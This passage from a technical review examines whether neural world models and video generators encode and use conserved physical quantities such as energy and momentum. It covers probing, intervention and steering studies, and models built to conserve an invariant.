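A second test used 392 computer-generated clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, covering 8 headings, 7 speeds and 7 starting points. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its heading only from about a third of the way through. (Each patch of video that enters V-JEPA 2 spans two frames, which probably helps with speed.)

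To see how widely the network spreads information about the heading, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe, removed the latent direction it used, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. This took 40 to 50 rounds for the heading, rising to 80 near the output, and about 20 for distinguishing possible from impossible. The latent directions for the two tasks overlapped no more than random ones would. They conclude that these networks, unlike a physics engine, don't store physical quantities compactly and reuse them.

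The count measures redundancy. Two latent directions, one for the sine of the heading and one for the cosine, can be enough to read the heading accurately, and the later rounds find further copies of the same information. These copies matter when changing the heading. Pushing the internal state along a single probe's direction left the decoded heading more than 80° from the target, while pushing along all the probes' directions brought it within half a degree. This experiment changed what a probe read but didn't test the network's later predictions.

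The balls rolled without friction or any force along their path, so their speed, heading, momentum and kinetic energy were exactly conserved within each clip. All four differed between clips. These probes therefore read conserved quantities, though that wasn't their purpose. Most averaged the internal state over the whole clip, which gives one reading per clip and can't show whether the reading would stay constant over time. The probes also covered only the encoder, not the part of V-JEPA 2 that predicts later encodings.

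Video generators show a similar pattern. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three generators that turn noise into a clip step by step. They ran the process backwards from real clips to recover the internal states along the way. A linear probe of the generator WAN-1.3B distinguished possible from impossible clips with 81 percent accuracy, averaged over two collections, compared with 71 percent for V-JEPA 2 Large. The middle and later layers again gave the best readings.

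The same probe did no better than guessing on the compressed video that the generators take as input. The information must still be present in a form that a linear probe can't use, because a decoder can rebuild the clip from the compressed version, impossible event included. Esmati and colleagues, however, describe the signal as absent from the compressed video. The comparison also doesn't show how well an untrained generator would do.

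They then used clips of a ball in flight and probed for its position and velocity at launch. R² was at least 0.99 for position and between 0.88 and 1.00 for velocity. Both quantities are constant for a given clip because they describe its start. The horizontal velocity is also conserved in the ordinary physical sense, because gravity doesn't change it.

### Objects that differ only in mass, drag and stiffness

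A single frame can show where an object is but not how heavy it is. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation around quantities of this kind. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and contact stiffness change from one episode to the next while its appearance stays the same. Each quantity affects a different part of the motion. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's velocity, and stiffness determines how sharply the contact force peaks. Drag determines how a gliding object slows down:

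v(t) = v(0) e^(−γt)

They trained several versions of a JEPA that differed in which sensors they received and which they had to predict. All versions received video and predicted their own future encodings. Linear probes gave these R² values:

| Other sensors received | Sensors predicted | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Finger motion and touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
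| None | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Finger motion and touch | Finger motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Training the network to predict touch made stiffness easier to read from its internal state, even when the network never received touch as an input. Giving it touch readings only as an input did not help. Stiffness barely affects how the object moves, so a network that predicts only video encodings gains little accuracy by tracking it. A search may likewise miss a conserved quantity that hardly affects what the network has to predict, even if the sensors reveal it clearly.

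The low scores for drag are partly due to the data. Tan and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate drag directly from the sensor readings. It scored only 0.41 on the same data, which mostly show the finger touching the object, but was almost perfect on free glides. Few probing studies make this kind of comparison, which is useful because without it a low score could mean either that the probed model discarded the information or that it never received it.

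In one setting, training the network to predict further ahead also made the object's position and velocity easier to read from its internal state. When the network was trained to predict only the next step, R² was 0.05 for position and 0.11 for velocity. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.90 and 0.35. The Telephone Theorem suggests that long-range prediction should favour quantities that last, but here it also helped with position and velocity, which change all the time.

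Tan and colleagues also checked whether the networks' forecasts depended on each quantity, and the results often differed from what the probes suggested. Drag was hard to read from one network, yet the glide distances it predicted fell with drag at almost exactly the right rate. Another network, given extra training that made drag easy to read, predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

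Mass, drag and stiffness stay fixed during an episode because they are parameters of it, not because of a conservation law. A search for invariants would still count them, as it would the colour of a wall, so searching one of these networks might well return stiffness before anything resembling energy.

### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the idea that a model that learns to predict well also learns good physics. They simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that an orbit became a sequence of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion symbols to predict the next one. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error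 from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network learned new tasks. Newtonian mechanics describes a planet and its star by their masses, relative position and relative velocity. If a network uses this state, it should give similar answers for similar states after a little retraining on some function of the state. They call the test an inductive bias probe, because an inductive bias is what a learner assumes about cases its data don't cover. They made 100 small datasets, each with a different weighted sum of the state's components as the output, and retrained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

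A second experiment asked for the force of gravity itself. Retrained on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used PySR to find a formula for its outputs. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that looked up the most similar known states recovered Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal rules of thumb. The odd formulas shouldn't be taken as those rules, though, because PySR always returns a formula, even when the predictions are so bad that the formula is meaningless.

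They found the same weakness in networks trained on the board game Othello, where a transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time. The Othello results also raise a doubt about the test, because a network can evidently score badly on it and still have learned a good deal about the board. By the test's measures, training on Othello games made the transformer no better at giving the same answer for the same board (0.70, against 0.71 for an untrained one) and worse at giving different answers for different boards (0.62 against 0.84). Yet the trained transformer was far better at learning new tasks about the board, such as predicting which colour had more pieces, where it reached 96 percent accuracy against 75 percent for the untrained one.

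Force isn't conserved. It changes around any orbit that isn't a perfect circle, while the planet's energy and angular momentum stay constant. Vafa and colleagues tested neither, but their method could be adapted to do so. To test energy, one would retrain the network on a label that depends only on it, supply that label at a few points of each orbit, and check whether the network's predictions stay the same around the whole orbit.

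### Two replies to the orbit study

Two groups responded in February 2026. Internò and colleagues attributed the earlier result to how it was measured. They repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe to the transformer, keeping the transformer's weights fixed. In new kinds of solar system, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a probe of the raw inputs. When they instead retrained the whole network to output the force, as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05.

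They traced the loss to the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original data covered a wide range of masses. Retraining on such narrow data weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but left its encoding of mass intact. This is good evidence that retraining can destroy the information it is supposed to measure. It is less clear how much of the gap this explains, because a probe fitted to more varied data would have had an advantage. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.83, and the probe's average error was 24.5 percent, so the transformer held a rough version of the force.

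Vafa and colleagues had already explained that they didn't rely on ordinary probes because many different quantities may be readable and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. This point is fair and consistent with the reply. The force was roughly readable before retraining, and the retrained network still failed to apply it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the design of the transformer instead. Because space is divided into 7,000 bins, the network starts with no information about which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe of the bins' encodings recovered their true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that encodes positions this inaccurately can't compute distances accurately, so it can't learn an inverse-square law either.

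Directly using the coordinates fixed the map but made errors build up quickly in rollouts. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training solved the error buildup. A linear probe could then read the force with an R² of about 0.9, close to what Internò and colleagues found. The R² reached 0.999 only when the network was limited to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's equations require.

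The version that saw 100 positions encoded the shape of the orbit instead. Linear probes recovered these quantities with an R² of about 0.998: half the length of the ellipse (a), half its width (b), and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the ellipse's long axis and grows with its elongation. For the version that saw only two positions, the scores were about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the long-context network Keplerian and the short-context one Newtonian, and regard the Keplerian one as fitting a curve without capturing the underlying mechanism.

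For someone looking for conserved quantities, the ranking is reversed. All the stars in this dataset have the same mass M, so the two lengths determine both of the familiar invariants. Per unit of the planet's mass, they are

energy = −GM / 2a and angular momentum = b √(GM / a)

The Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector is also conserved, so the "curve-fitter" had encoded a full set of the orbit's conserved quantities in a form that a linear probe could read almost perfectly. It also predicted better over long stretches than the Newtonian version. This agrees with the argument that conserved quantities become useful when the data are noisy. Two noisy positions give a poor estimate of the orbit's shape, but a hundred give a better one because their errors largely average out.

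A high score for a conserved quantity also says something that a high score for position doesn't. The true value never changes along an orbit, so any change in the probe's reading is error, and R² limits the total error. If the probe is scored at many points of each orbit, the invariance ratio of its reading can be at most about

(1 − R²) / R²

An R² of 0.998 leaves a fraction 0.002 of the variance unexplained, so the probe's reading is nearly constant while the network follows a real orbit. The reading could still drift in a rollout.

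### Distributed codes and a search over a few directions

None of these studies followed a conserved quantity through a rollout to see whether the network preserved it. Researchers have probed for energy in Liao and Cao's pendulum network and in Poseidon-B, a network pretrained on fluid flows, but a probe score on real data can't show whether those networks preserve energy during a rollout either. Testing this would take little compute. One would fit the probe on real trajectories, freeze it, and apply it at every step of a rollout. The main complication is that a probe fitted to encodings of real observations may be inaccurate on the slightly different states that a rollout produces.

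The spread-out codes that Joseph and colleagues found make a quantity easier to find with a search like Bao's, because the search needs only one good copy out of many. But Bao's search kept only 12 latent directions, and the copies may all lie outside the most variable directions. The choice of layer also matters, because the physical information in these networks was easiest to read in the middle layers and weaker near the output.

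Keeping 50 directions instead of 12 would raise the number of features in Bao's search from 1,819 to 316,250. If the search allowed products of at most two coordinates instead of four, 50 directions would produce only 1,325 features. Linear probes could read the speed of a rolling ball and the shape of an orbit, so simple formulas over many directions may work better for large networks than complicated formulas over a few. A purely linear search of a state with 1,024 numbers has 1,024 weights to fit. It would need many more trajectories than the 392 clips of rolling balls to avoid overfitting.

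Redundancy is a bigger obstacle to correcting a quantity than to finding it. Bao's correction moved the latent state along only 12 directions. If other copies of the energy lie outside those directions, the correction leaves them unchanged, and the network may use them instead. Similarly, when Joseph and colleagues moved the internal state along one probe's direction, the decoded heading barely changed. A search could therefore return a function that tracks energy almost perfectly, but changing that function's value might have little effect on the network's predictions.

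## Intervention tests: whether a model uses the quantity it encodes

Showing that a network uses a quantity requires intervening on the quantity's internal value, because a probe can't show this. Interpretability researchers developed this kind of experiment mainly on language models. Liao and Cao applied it to conserved quantities in July 2026, with a pendulum network as their main example.

### Swapping one swing's energy for another's

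The test starts with a trained network whose weights stay fixed. Liao and Cao fit a linear probe for the energy at the layer where it reads best, and take the direction of the probe's weights, û, scaled to length 1. They then pick two states at random, a target with internal state h and a donor with internal state h′, and give the target the donor's value along û:

h_new = h + û(û · h′ − û · h)

For example, suppose the target swing has 4.9 joules and its internal state has a component of 0.7 along û, while the donor has 11.2 joules and a component of 1.6. The swap adds 0.9û to the target's internal state. The probe now reads 11.2 joules, and the part of the state perpendicular to û is unchanged.

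Next, they run the rest of the network for one step and record the change in g, a number computed from the output. After repeating this for many pairs, they calculate the transfer correlation τ, the correlation between the change in g and the difference in energy between donor and target. A τ near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a τ near 0 means it doesn't. As controls, they repeat the test with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled energies.

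They use two versions of g. The first is a coordinate of the network's predicted next state. The second is the output of a small extra network, called a head, which they train to compute an energy-related quantity from the same fixed internal state. For the pendulum, this quantity is the largest angle of its swing, which depends only on its energy.

| System | Conserved quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, head |
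|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Pendulum, recurrent network | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Circuit with a coil and a capacitor | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Kepler orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
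| Wave on a grid of 32 points | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Poseidon-B, fluid flow | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Poseidon-B, which other researchers had pretrained, has 158 million parameters. (Its kinetic energy is only approximately conserved, because viscosity slowly removes it.)

The wave result isn't a case of a network encoding energy without using it. According to the text of the paper, a probe of the network trained on next states reads the wave's energy with an R² of only 0.13. The R² of 0.99 comes from a different network, trained to output an energy-related target. In the orbit systems, τ for the head is 1.00 in one and 0.35 in the other, which is puzzling because both obey the same inverse-square law and the probe reads angular momentum equally well in both.

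### Why one-step prediction can do without energy

Liao and Cao explain the near-zero values by redundancy. Their pendulum network receives the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and over a short time Δt the next state is approximately

θ_next = θ + ωΔt and ω_next = ω − (g/l) sin θ Δt

Energy appears in neither formula. It is a function of θ and ω, so once the network has both, energy adds no information about the next state. Liao and Cao call this the worst possible training task for finding an invariant that a network uses. When they forced the pendulum's state through a layer of only two numbers, the layer kept the state, and a linear probe for energy scored an R² of 0.003, as expected from a linear probe of θ and ω alone.

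But a redundant quantity can still be used. The angle, the energy and the direction of motion also determine the pendulum's state, because the energy gives the speed:

|ω| = √(2(E − mgl(1 − cos θ)) / ml²)

A network could store those three and predict equally well, so it doesn't need energy. Finding out whether a particular network uses energy anyway requires an experiment.

The argument also depends on the network receiving the full state. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained small transformers on recordings of frictionless springs with different natural frequencies. Position and velocity at one moment don't determine the frequency, so the transformer has to infer it from earlier steps. They concluded that the transformers compute the frequency-dependent matrix that turns one state into the next. A search for invariants would count the frequency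 as conserved, since it is fixed within each recording. A pendulum's energy could become similarly useful in video or noisy data, where the network has to combine many frames to estimate the state.

### What the two readouts can detect

τ can be zero even when the prediction changes. For example, a network could store the angle, energy and direction of motion and compute the speed from them, so that it depends on energy completely. Giving it a donor's higher energy makes the predicted pendulum move faster. Its angular velocity rises if it is swinging to the right and becomes more negative if it is swinging to the left. With equal numbers of both, the correlation between the change in angular velocity and the change in energy is about zero.

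Liao and Cao describe their next-state readout as an output coordinate that is sensitive to the invariant, which for the pendulum is presumably the angular velocity. If so, their test would also give this energy-using network a τ of about zero. They also report a slope, but it is signed, so it cancels in the same way. Using the energy of the predicted next state as g fixes this, because that energy rises with the donor's energy whichever way the pendulum is moving.

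The high values for the head have the opposite problem, because they are partly built in. Suppose the head is linear and has the same weights w as the probe. The swap changes its output by

w · û(û · h′ − û · h) = w · h′ − w · h

This is the head's output for the donor minus its output for the target. If the probe reads energy almost perfectly, the change almost equals the true difference in energy, and τ is close to 1. The calculation doesn't involve the rest of the network, so an untrained network with readable energy would pass too. A head that outputs the turning point isn't identical to the probe, but its output still depends on energy by design. Liao and Cao conclude that "the objective decides" whether a network uses an invariant, but this experiment changed only the head's objective, not the network's own training objective.

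They also propose a rule for predicting τ. The τ for the next state is far from zero when the conserved quantity is close to a weighted sum of the outputs, and near zero when the relation is nonlinear with no linear part. Their main example is two bodies joined by a spring, whose total momentum is a weighted sum of their velocities. For this system they report a τ of −1.02, but a correlation can't be below −1, so this figure may be a slope. Another part of the paper gives −0.69. It is odd that both values are negative, since a higher momentum should raise the predicted velocities.

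When the output was instead asinh(P), which increases with the momentum P but compresses large values, τ was +0.60. Liao and Cao consider this their cleanest control, because the system and the invariant stay the same and only the output's formula changes. But the new output is computed from momentum alone, so it has to depend on momentum. For the near-zero values, the rule describes exactly the cases in which positive and negative changes would cancel.

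They compared two depths in Poseidon-B. At the deepest layer, τ was 0.06 for both kinetic energy and the fluid's total velocity in one direction. Near the output, τ was 0.36 for total velocity and −0.04 for kinetic energy. These results fit their rule, but they also fit cancellation, because kinetic energy rises when the fluid speeds up in either direction.

### One direction may miss other copies

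As with Bao's correction, overwriting one copy of a quantity leaves any others in place. Liao and Cao found signs of such copies. They estimate that the rest of the network restored between 76 and 99.9 percent of a swap's effect within one step. They also varied the width of a pendulum network whose head output the energy-related target:

| Hidden width | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
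| Probe R² | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| τ, head | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The output of the widest network depends on energy by construction, yet its τ is only 0.19. A more conservative version of the estimate gave 0.17 for the pendulum's head instead of 0.97. Liao and Cao therefore call their high values lower bounds. By the same reasoning, their low values are also lower bounds, but they treat those as evidence that the network doesn't use energy. Their best answer to this objection is that overwriting 5 or 16 directions at once, at either of two layers, affected the next state no more than overwriting random directions did. That check would be convincing if effects couldn't cancel in the readout.

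Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that failed interventions are common. They trained 25 transformers to infer w from examples of y = wx and apply it to a new x, and then tried to set the internal value of w to 0.5. The output changed to match the new value in 4 models, changed partly in 5 and didn't change as intended in 16. Some of those 16 may not have used w, because a network can also get the answer by multiplying an earlier y by the ratio of the two x values. Others may have used w in a form that the intervention didn't change.

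An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed in language models. Suppose that a direction d tracks a quantity but later layers don't use it, while a direction m can change the output but normally stays at zero. Suppose also that the donor has a d-component of 1 and the target has one of −1. Swapping the component along the diagonal between d and m adds d + m to the target, which sets its m-component to 1. The output then changes as if the network used the quantity, even though it normally doesn't. The risk is greatest when a researcher chooses the direction for its effect on the output. Liao and Cao chose theirs with a probe, so they were more likely to miss a real effect than to create a false one.

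Their networks probably don't use energy for one-step prediction, mainly because, by the redundancy argument, using it wouldn't help. The measured τ is weaker evidence for this than its closeness to zero suggests.

### Twelve models and a shortcut

Liao and Cao also claim that their measure predicts which models fail out of distribution. They tested twelve models trained on a task with a spurious shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A probe recovered the relevant invariant from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. The difference between τ for the head and τ for the model's own output correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy at 0.97.

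The twelve models form two clusters. Six relied on the shortcut, with a difference of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14, and the other six had a difference of about 0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. With two tight clusters, any measurement that separates them will have a correlation close to 1 with accuracy, so the 0.97 adds little to a comparison of the two groups. Liao and Cao don't describe the task, so it is hard to tell what separated the groups or whether the invariant was physical. A better test would use models that rely on the shortcut to many different degrees.

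### Steering with concept vectors

Researchers have also used steering to try to change the physics that larger models represent. Steering adds a concept vector, a direction that stands for some property, to a model's internal state.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a probe on VideoMAE, a video network, to tell possible events from impossible ones. The probe was right 70 percent of the time at layer 5. Adding its weight vector to the internal state pushed the estimated probability that a clip was impossible to 1, and subtracting it pushed the probability to 0. But Alam measured that probability with the same probe, and adding a probe's weight vector to an internal state always raises the probe's score, whether or not the network uses the information. Alam also reports that adding the vector at layers 6 to 11 had no effect,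 and concludes that the physics is localised at layer 5 and earlier. This result was guaranteed, because a change at layer 6 or later can't affect a reading taken at layer 5.

Joseph and colleagues were more careful when they steered the heading of a rolling ball, because they checked the result with a new probe trained on different clips. Steering along the directions of 20 probes reduced the average distance from the target heading from 83° to 12°. They also blocked attention between nearby patches in a group of layers, which cut the R² for heading from 0.97 to 0.14 but barely changed the network's ability to classify photographs. Both experiments give some information about how the network builds its encoding of heading, but they still use probes to measure the effect on heading.

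Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, tested directly how changing a network's internal states affects its predictions. Their network, Walrus, learned from many kinds of physical simulation. They averaged its internal states over fluid flows with vortices, then subtracted the average for smooth flows to get a vortex vector. Adding this vector to the internal states during a rollout created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed existing ones. Similar vectors made a fluid mix more or less, or made its motion develop faster or slower. The vortex vector even turned moving spots in a simulated chemical reaction into spirals.

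Fear and colleagues leave open whether these effects are physical. Walrus might have simulated a small disturbance correctly, followed altered laws, or only made the picture look more like a vortex. The last is a concern because they added the vector just before the decoder, and the basic version of the vector preserved the average vortex's spatial pattern. A version averaged over space still produced a vortex, though a less well-formed one. Conservation laws offer a check, since total kinetic energy can only fall in an incompressible flow with nothing driving it. A steered rollout in which it rises can't be physical.

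A straight push can also take the internal state somewhere that no real observation would. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, demonstrated this with a world model of a car in a valley. When they moved the encoding in a straight line from one car position to another further up the hill, the decoded frames showed a blurred or ambiguous car, which then jumped to the end point. When they followed the curve of encodings for the positions in between, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Liao and Cao's swap is also a straight push. It can combine one swing's energy with another's angle and velocity in a way that never occurs in real data, and the network's response to such a state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

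### Edits that change the generated video

The most thorough causal test so far concerns frequency rather than energy. In *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained video generators on clips of a coloured mass on a spring. Each clip had a constant colour and frequency, and red masses always oscillated slowly and blue ones quickly, so either property could predict the motion. They then showed the generators new combinations, such as a red mass moving fast. Across a range of colours, three generators followed the observed motion in 51 to 73 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from following colour alone.

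To correct a failure, they used two clips that differed only in colour, one of which the generator continued with the right frequency. They recorded the difference between the internal states for the observed frames and added it to the run that had gone wrong. They then tracked the mass in the finished video and measured

recovery = (edited frequency − wrong frequency) / (right frequency − wrong frequency)

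Recovery was between 0.75 and 1.25 in 92 percent of new cases. Keeping only four numbers from the edit lowered this to 88 percent. Wang and colleagues could also predict those four numbers without the matching clip, using the desired frequency and the mass's position and velocity in the last observed frame. This worked in 86 percent of cases. A similar edit for the strength of gravity worked on videos of falling objects. The spring edit also shifted the mass's colour towards the one that went with the new frequency in training, so it seems to switch the generator between two learned combinations of frequency and colour.

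The edits changed the video only when made in the early layers, although their signal remained measurable through to the last layer. The same edit had no effect past a narrow range of depths, by which point attention had already copied the motion from the observed frames into the frames being generated. In one generator, amplifying part of this copying eightfold restored the right motion in 56 percent of 48 failures, but amplifying it sixteenfold mostly produced frequencies outside both trained ranges.

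Editing a network at the layer where a probe works best may no longer change the output, even though the information is easy to read there. This problem matters less for Liao and Cao's small pendulum networks, which have few layers, than for Poseidon-B or a large world model.

Wang and colleagues also provide better evidence than the twelve models that interventions can predict later behaviour. Across 15 generators, early errors that further training corrected had been open to editing at an average of 3.8 more of the 31 tested depths than errors that persisted. In a pretrained generator with 1.3 billion parameters, training on grey masses before coloured ones raised the share of conflicting clips that followed the observed motion from 9 to 80 percent. The experiment also shows that a network can retain a physical constant in usable form even when an irrelevant constant, here colour, controls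 its output, which is encouraging for searches.

### One step against fifty

Liao and Cao's result seems at first to conflict with Bao's. Bao reduced the error of DreamerV3's 50-step rollouts by about 3 percent by restoring an energy-like quantity, and it isn't obvious why that would help if a network doesn't use energy.

A simple simulator shows that both can be true. Let it advance a mass on a spring by the rule

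x_next = x + 0.1v and v_next = v − 0.1x

The rule uses only position and velocity. Squaring and adding the two equations gives

x_next² + v_next² = 1.01(x² + v²)

so the energy grows by 1 percent per step. After 50 steps, it is 64 percent too high and the swings are 28 percent too wide. Now rescale x and v after every step to restore the original energy. The swings stay the right width, and after 50 steps the mass is less than 1° out of phase. The correction removes nearly all the error from a simulator that never used energy, because restoring the energy also repairs the position and velocity that the rule does use.

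Bao's correction works in the same way, because moving the latent state can change the encoded angle and velocity. The improvement is evidence that departing from the right level set causes some of the rollout error, but not that DreamerV3 computes its predictions from energy. Liao and Cao test the second claim, and their result doesn't imply that restoring energy would be useless.

The length of the prediction matters too. Liao and Cao's time step is 0.02 seconds, which is too short for a prediction of a pendulum's motion to go far wrong. Over 50 of Bao's steps, the energy determines how high the pendulum rises and whether it goes over the top. Errors also have time to grow. When Bao pushed the latent state slightly, the displacement after 40 steps was about six times the initial push.

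The networks differ as well, since DreamerV3 receives only video. Energy might help it work out the velocity, but neither experiment tested this.

### An experiment that would decide

A pendulum's angle and velocity determine its energy, so a decisive test has to make the encoded energy inconsistent with the encoded angle and velocity, much as Wang and colleagues set colour against motion. The natural choice is a DreamerV3 model trained on videos of a frictionless pendulum. A researcher would fit probes for angle, velocity and energy, using enough directions to catch redundant copies, then replace the energy reading with a donor's while leaving the angle and velocity readings unchanged. The model would then predict 50 steps without new frames, and the researcher would track the pendulum in the decoded video and calculate its energy after each step.

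If the pendulum in the video took on the donor's energy, the model would be using its internal value for energy. If it kept the energy implied by its angle and velocity, the model would be working from those two. Three comparisons would make the answer trustworthy:

- Replacing the whole latent state with the donor's should produce the donor's energy, which checks the measurement.
- A random edit of the same size shows how much any disturbance changes the energy.
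- The same kind of edit in a network trained to output energy has to change that output. If it doesn't, the edit is too weak to detect use.

Repeating the test with full states, clean video and noisy video would check the redundancy argument. If the argument is right, there should be almost no response with full states, and the response could be larger as the observations get worse. Applying Bao's correction to the same networks would show whether restoring energy helps only those that use it or also helps the others, as the spring simulator results suggest. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, although pendulum models like Bao's are quick to train.

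## Models built to conserve a quantity

When a search or an intervention finds nothing in an ordinary world model, the quantity may be missing or the method may have failed to detect it. In a model built to conserve a quantity, the quantity is known to be present, so finding nothing means the method failed. This makes such models good tests for a search like Bao's, since a search that fails there shouldn't be trusted when it finds nothing elsewhere. Nobody seems to have run Bao's search on one. These models also show how far the quantity a network conserves can be from the energy of the system it predicts.

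### Three ways to build in an invariant

The Hamiltonian neural networks that Greydanus and colleagues introduced take positions q and momenta p and output one number, H. Differentiating H and applying Hamilton's equations gives the predicted motion. Training minimises

‖∂H/∂p − dq/dt‖ + ‖∂H/∂q + dp/dt‖

which is the mismatch between the predicted motion and the recorded one. The network never receives an energy value. Its motion keeps H constant whatever its weights are, apart from numerical error. When q and p are the true positions and momenta, the loss also determines H up to an added constant, because any other function of H would predict the wrong speeds, as in Bao's flow alignment. On simulated springs and pendulums, the learned H closely matched the true energy apart from an offset.

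The network has this invariant even when the real system has none. After training on data from a real pendulum with slight friction, the network kept the energy roughly constant, while the real pendulum lost energy.

Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021), in *Noether Networks*, used a softer method. Their model first makes a draft rollout, then measures how much a learned function g changes along it:

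Σ |g(x₀) − g(x_t)|²

It adjusts the predictor's weights by one gradient step to reduce this sum, then makes the final rollout. Training optimises g so that the adjustment improves the final prediction. A g that always outputs the same number produces no adjustment and therefore no improvement, so training does not favour it.

For a simulated pendulum, they generated 41,460 formulas and found 210 that stayed nearly constant along the recorded motion. To choose among these, they used each one as the conserved quantity g and compared the resulting predictions. The best formula was p² − 2.99 cos q, where the true coefficient is 3. The method also predicted the motion of the real pendulum with friction better than a Hamiltonian network did, because it encourages conservation without enforcing it.

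On videos of objects sliding down a ramp, the gains were small, and it is less clear what g learned. Its most variable output depended mainly on the sliding object, and another depended on a human hand whenever one was in view. The original predictor tended to turn unfamiliar objects into familiar ones, so keeping an object's appearance constant would help. A useful invariant of a video model may therefore be unrelated to energy.

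Matsubara and Yaguchi (2022), in *FINDE*, enforce conservation by projection. One network proposes a rate of change f̂ for the state, and another outputs a quantity V. The model removes the part of f̂ that would change V:

f = f̂ − ∇V (∇V · f̂) / ‖∇V‖²

Taking the dot product of both sides with ∇V gives zero, so V stays constant. Both networks learn together from the recorded motion. The same approach works for several quantities at once, and a second version conserves V exactly over finite time steps. To estimate how many conserved quantities a system has, a researcher trains models with different numbers of them and sees which predicts best.

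For a double pendulum described by the horizontal and vertical positions of its weights, the best number of conserved quantities was five, and predictions failed badly with six. One of the five is the energy, and the other four express the fixed lengths of the two rods. These four have the same values on every trajectory, like an encoder's constraints on latent states.

The number of conserved quantities found can also be too low. For two bodies attracting each other, Matsubara and Yaguchi started from a Hamiltonian network and found two further quantities, the horizontal and vertical momentum. Angular momentum is also conserved, but adding a third quantity made the predictions much worse. Osaka University's *The conservation laws of a dynamical system are no mystery* (2023) describes FINDE as finding the conservation laws in all the test systems, which overstates this result. Matsubara and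 Yaguchi treat the number that gives the best predictions as only a minimum.

### Which assumption produced the gains

Early work on Hamiltonian networks credited their better predictions to energy conservation. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by separating the networks' assumptions. Later versions assumed that positions change only through velocities and that forces act only on momenta. This second-order structure also holds for systems with friction or motors, so it doesn't depend on energy conservation.

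When Gruver and colleagues gave an ordinary network second-order structure, it predicted about as well as a Hamiltonian one on many systems. Training ordinary networks with a penalty for motion that wasn't symplectic brought almost no benefit. Symplectic motion, which Hamilton's equations produce, preserves areas in the plane of position and momentum. The remaining advantage of Hamiltonian networks appeared in systems described by angles, such as chains of pendulums, where the energy has a much shorter formula than the accelerations. On simulated robots with motors and contacts, Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones.

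They also found that a Hamiltonian network conserved the true energy no better than an ordinary network with the same prediction error. They attribute this to training, which matches only the slopes of H to the data, so small errors in slope can add up to a large difference in H.

Let Ĥ be the learned energy and H the true one, and suppose the slope of Ĥ − H is at most δ throughout a region of width D. Then Ĥ − H can vary by at most about δD across the region. Since Ĥ stays constant along a rollout, the true energy can't drift by more than that while the rollout stays in the region, however long it lasts.

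*A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) compared a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary network of almost the same size, using the same data and the same numerical method for rollouts. Over about 16 swings of a pendulum, the largest error in the true energy was 0.0002 for the Hamiltonian network and 0.009 for the ordinary one, a 42-fold difference. The Hamiltonian network's error stopped growing within the first swing. Its typical error in the rates of change was about 0.0003, and the states covered a region about 3 units wide, so the predicted limit on its energy error was roughly 0.001.

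Second-order structure can't explain this gain, because neither network had it. The result probably differs from the 2022 one because of the systems tested. Gruver and colleagues used chains of pendulums and springs, which can be chaotic, and a long rollout of a chaotic system can easily reach states where the learned slopes are inaccurate.

### The model's energy and the decoded energy

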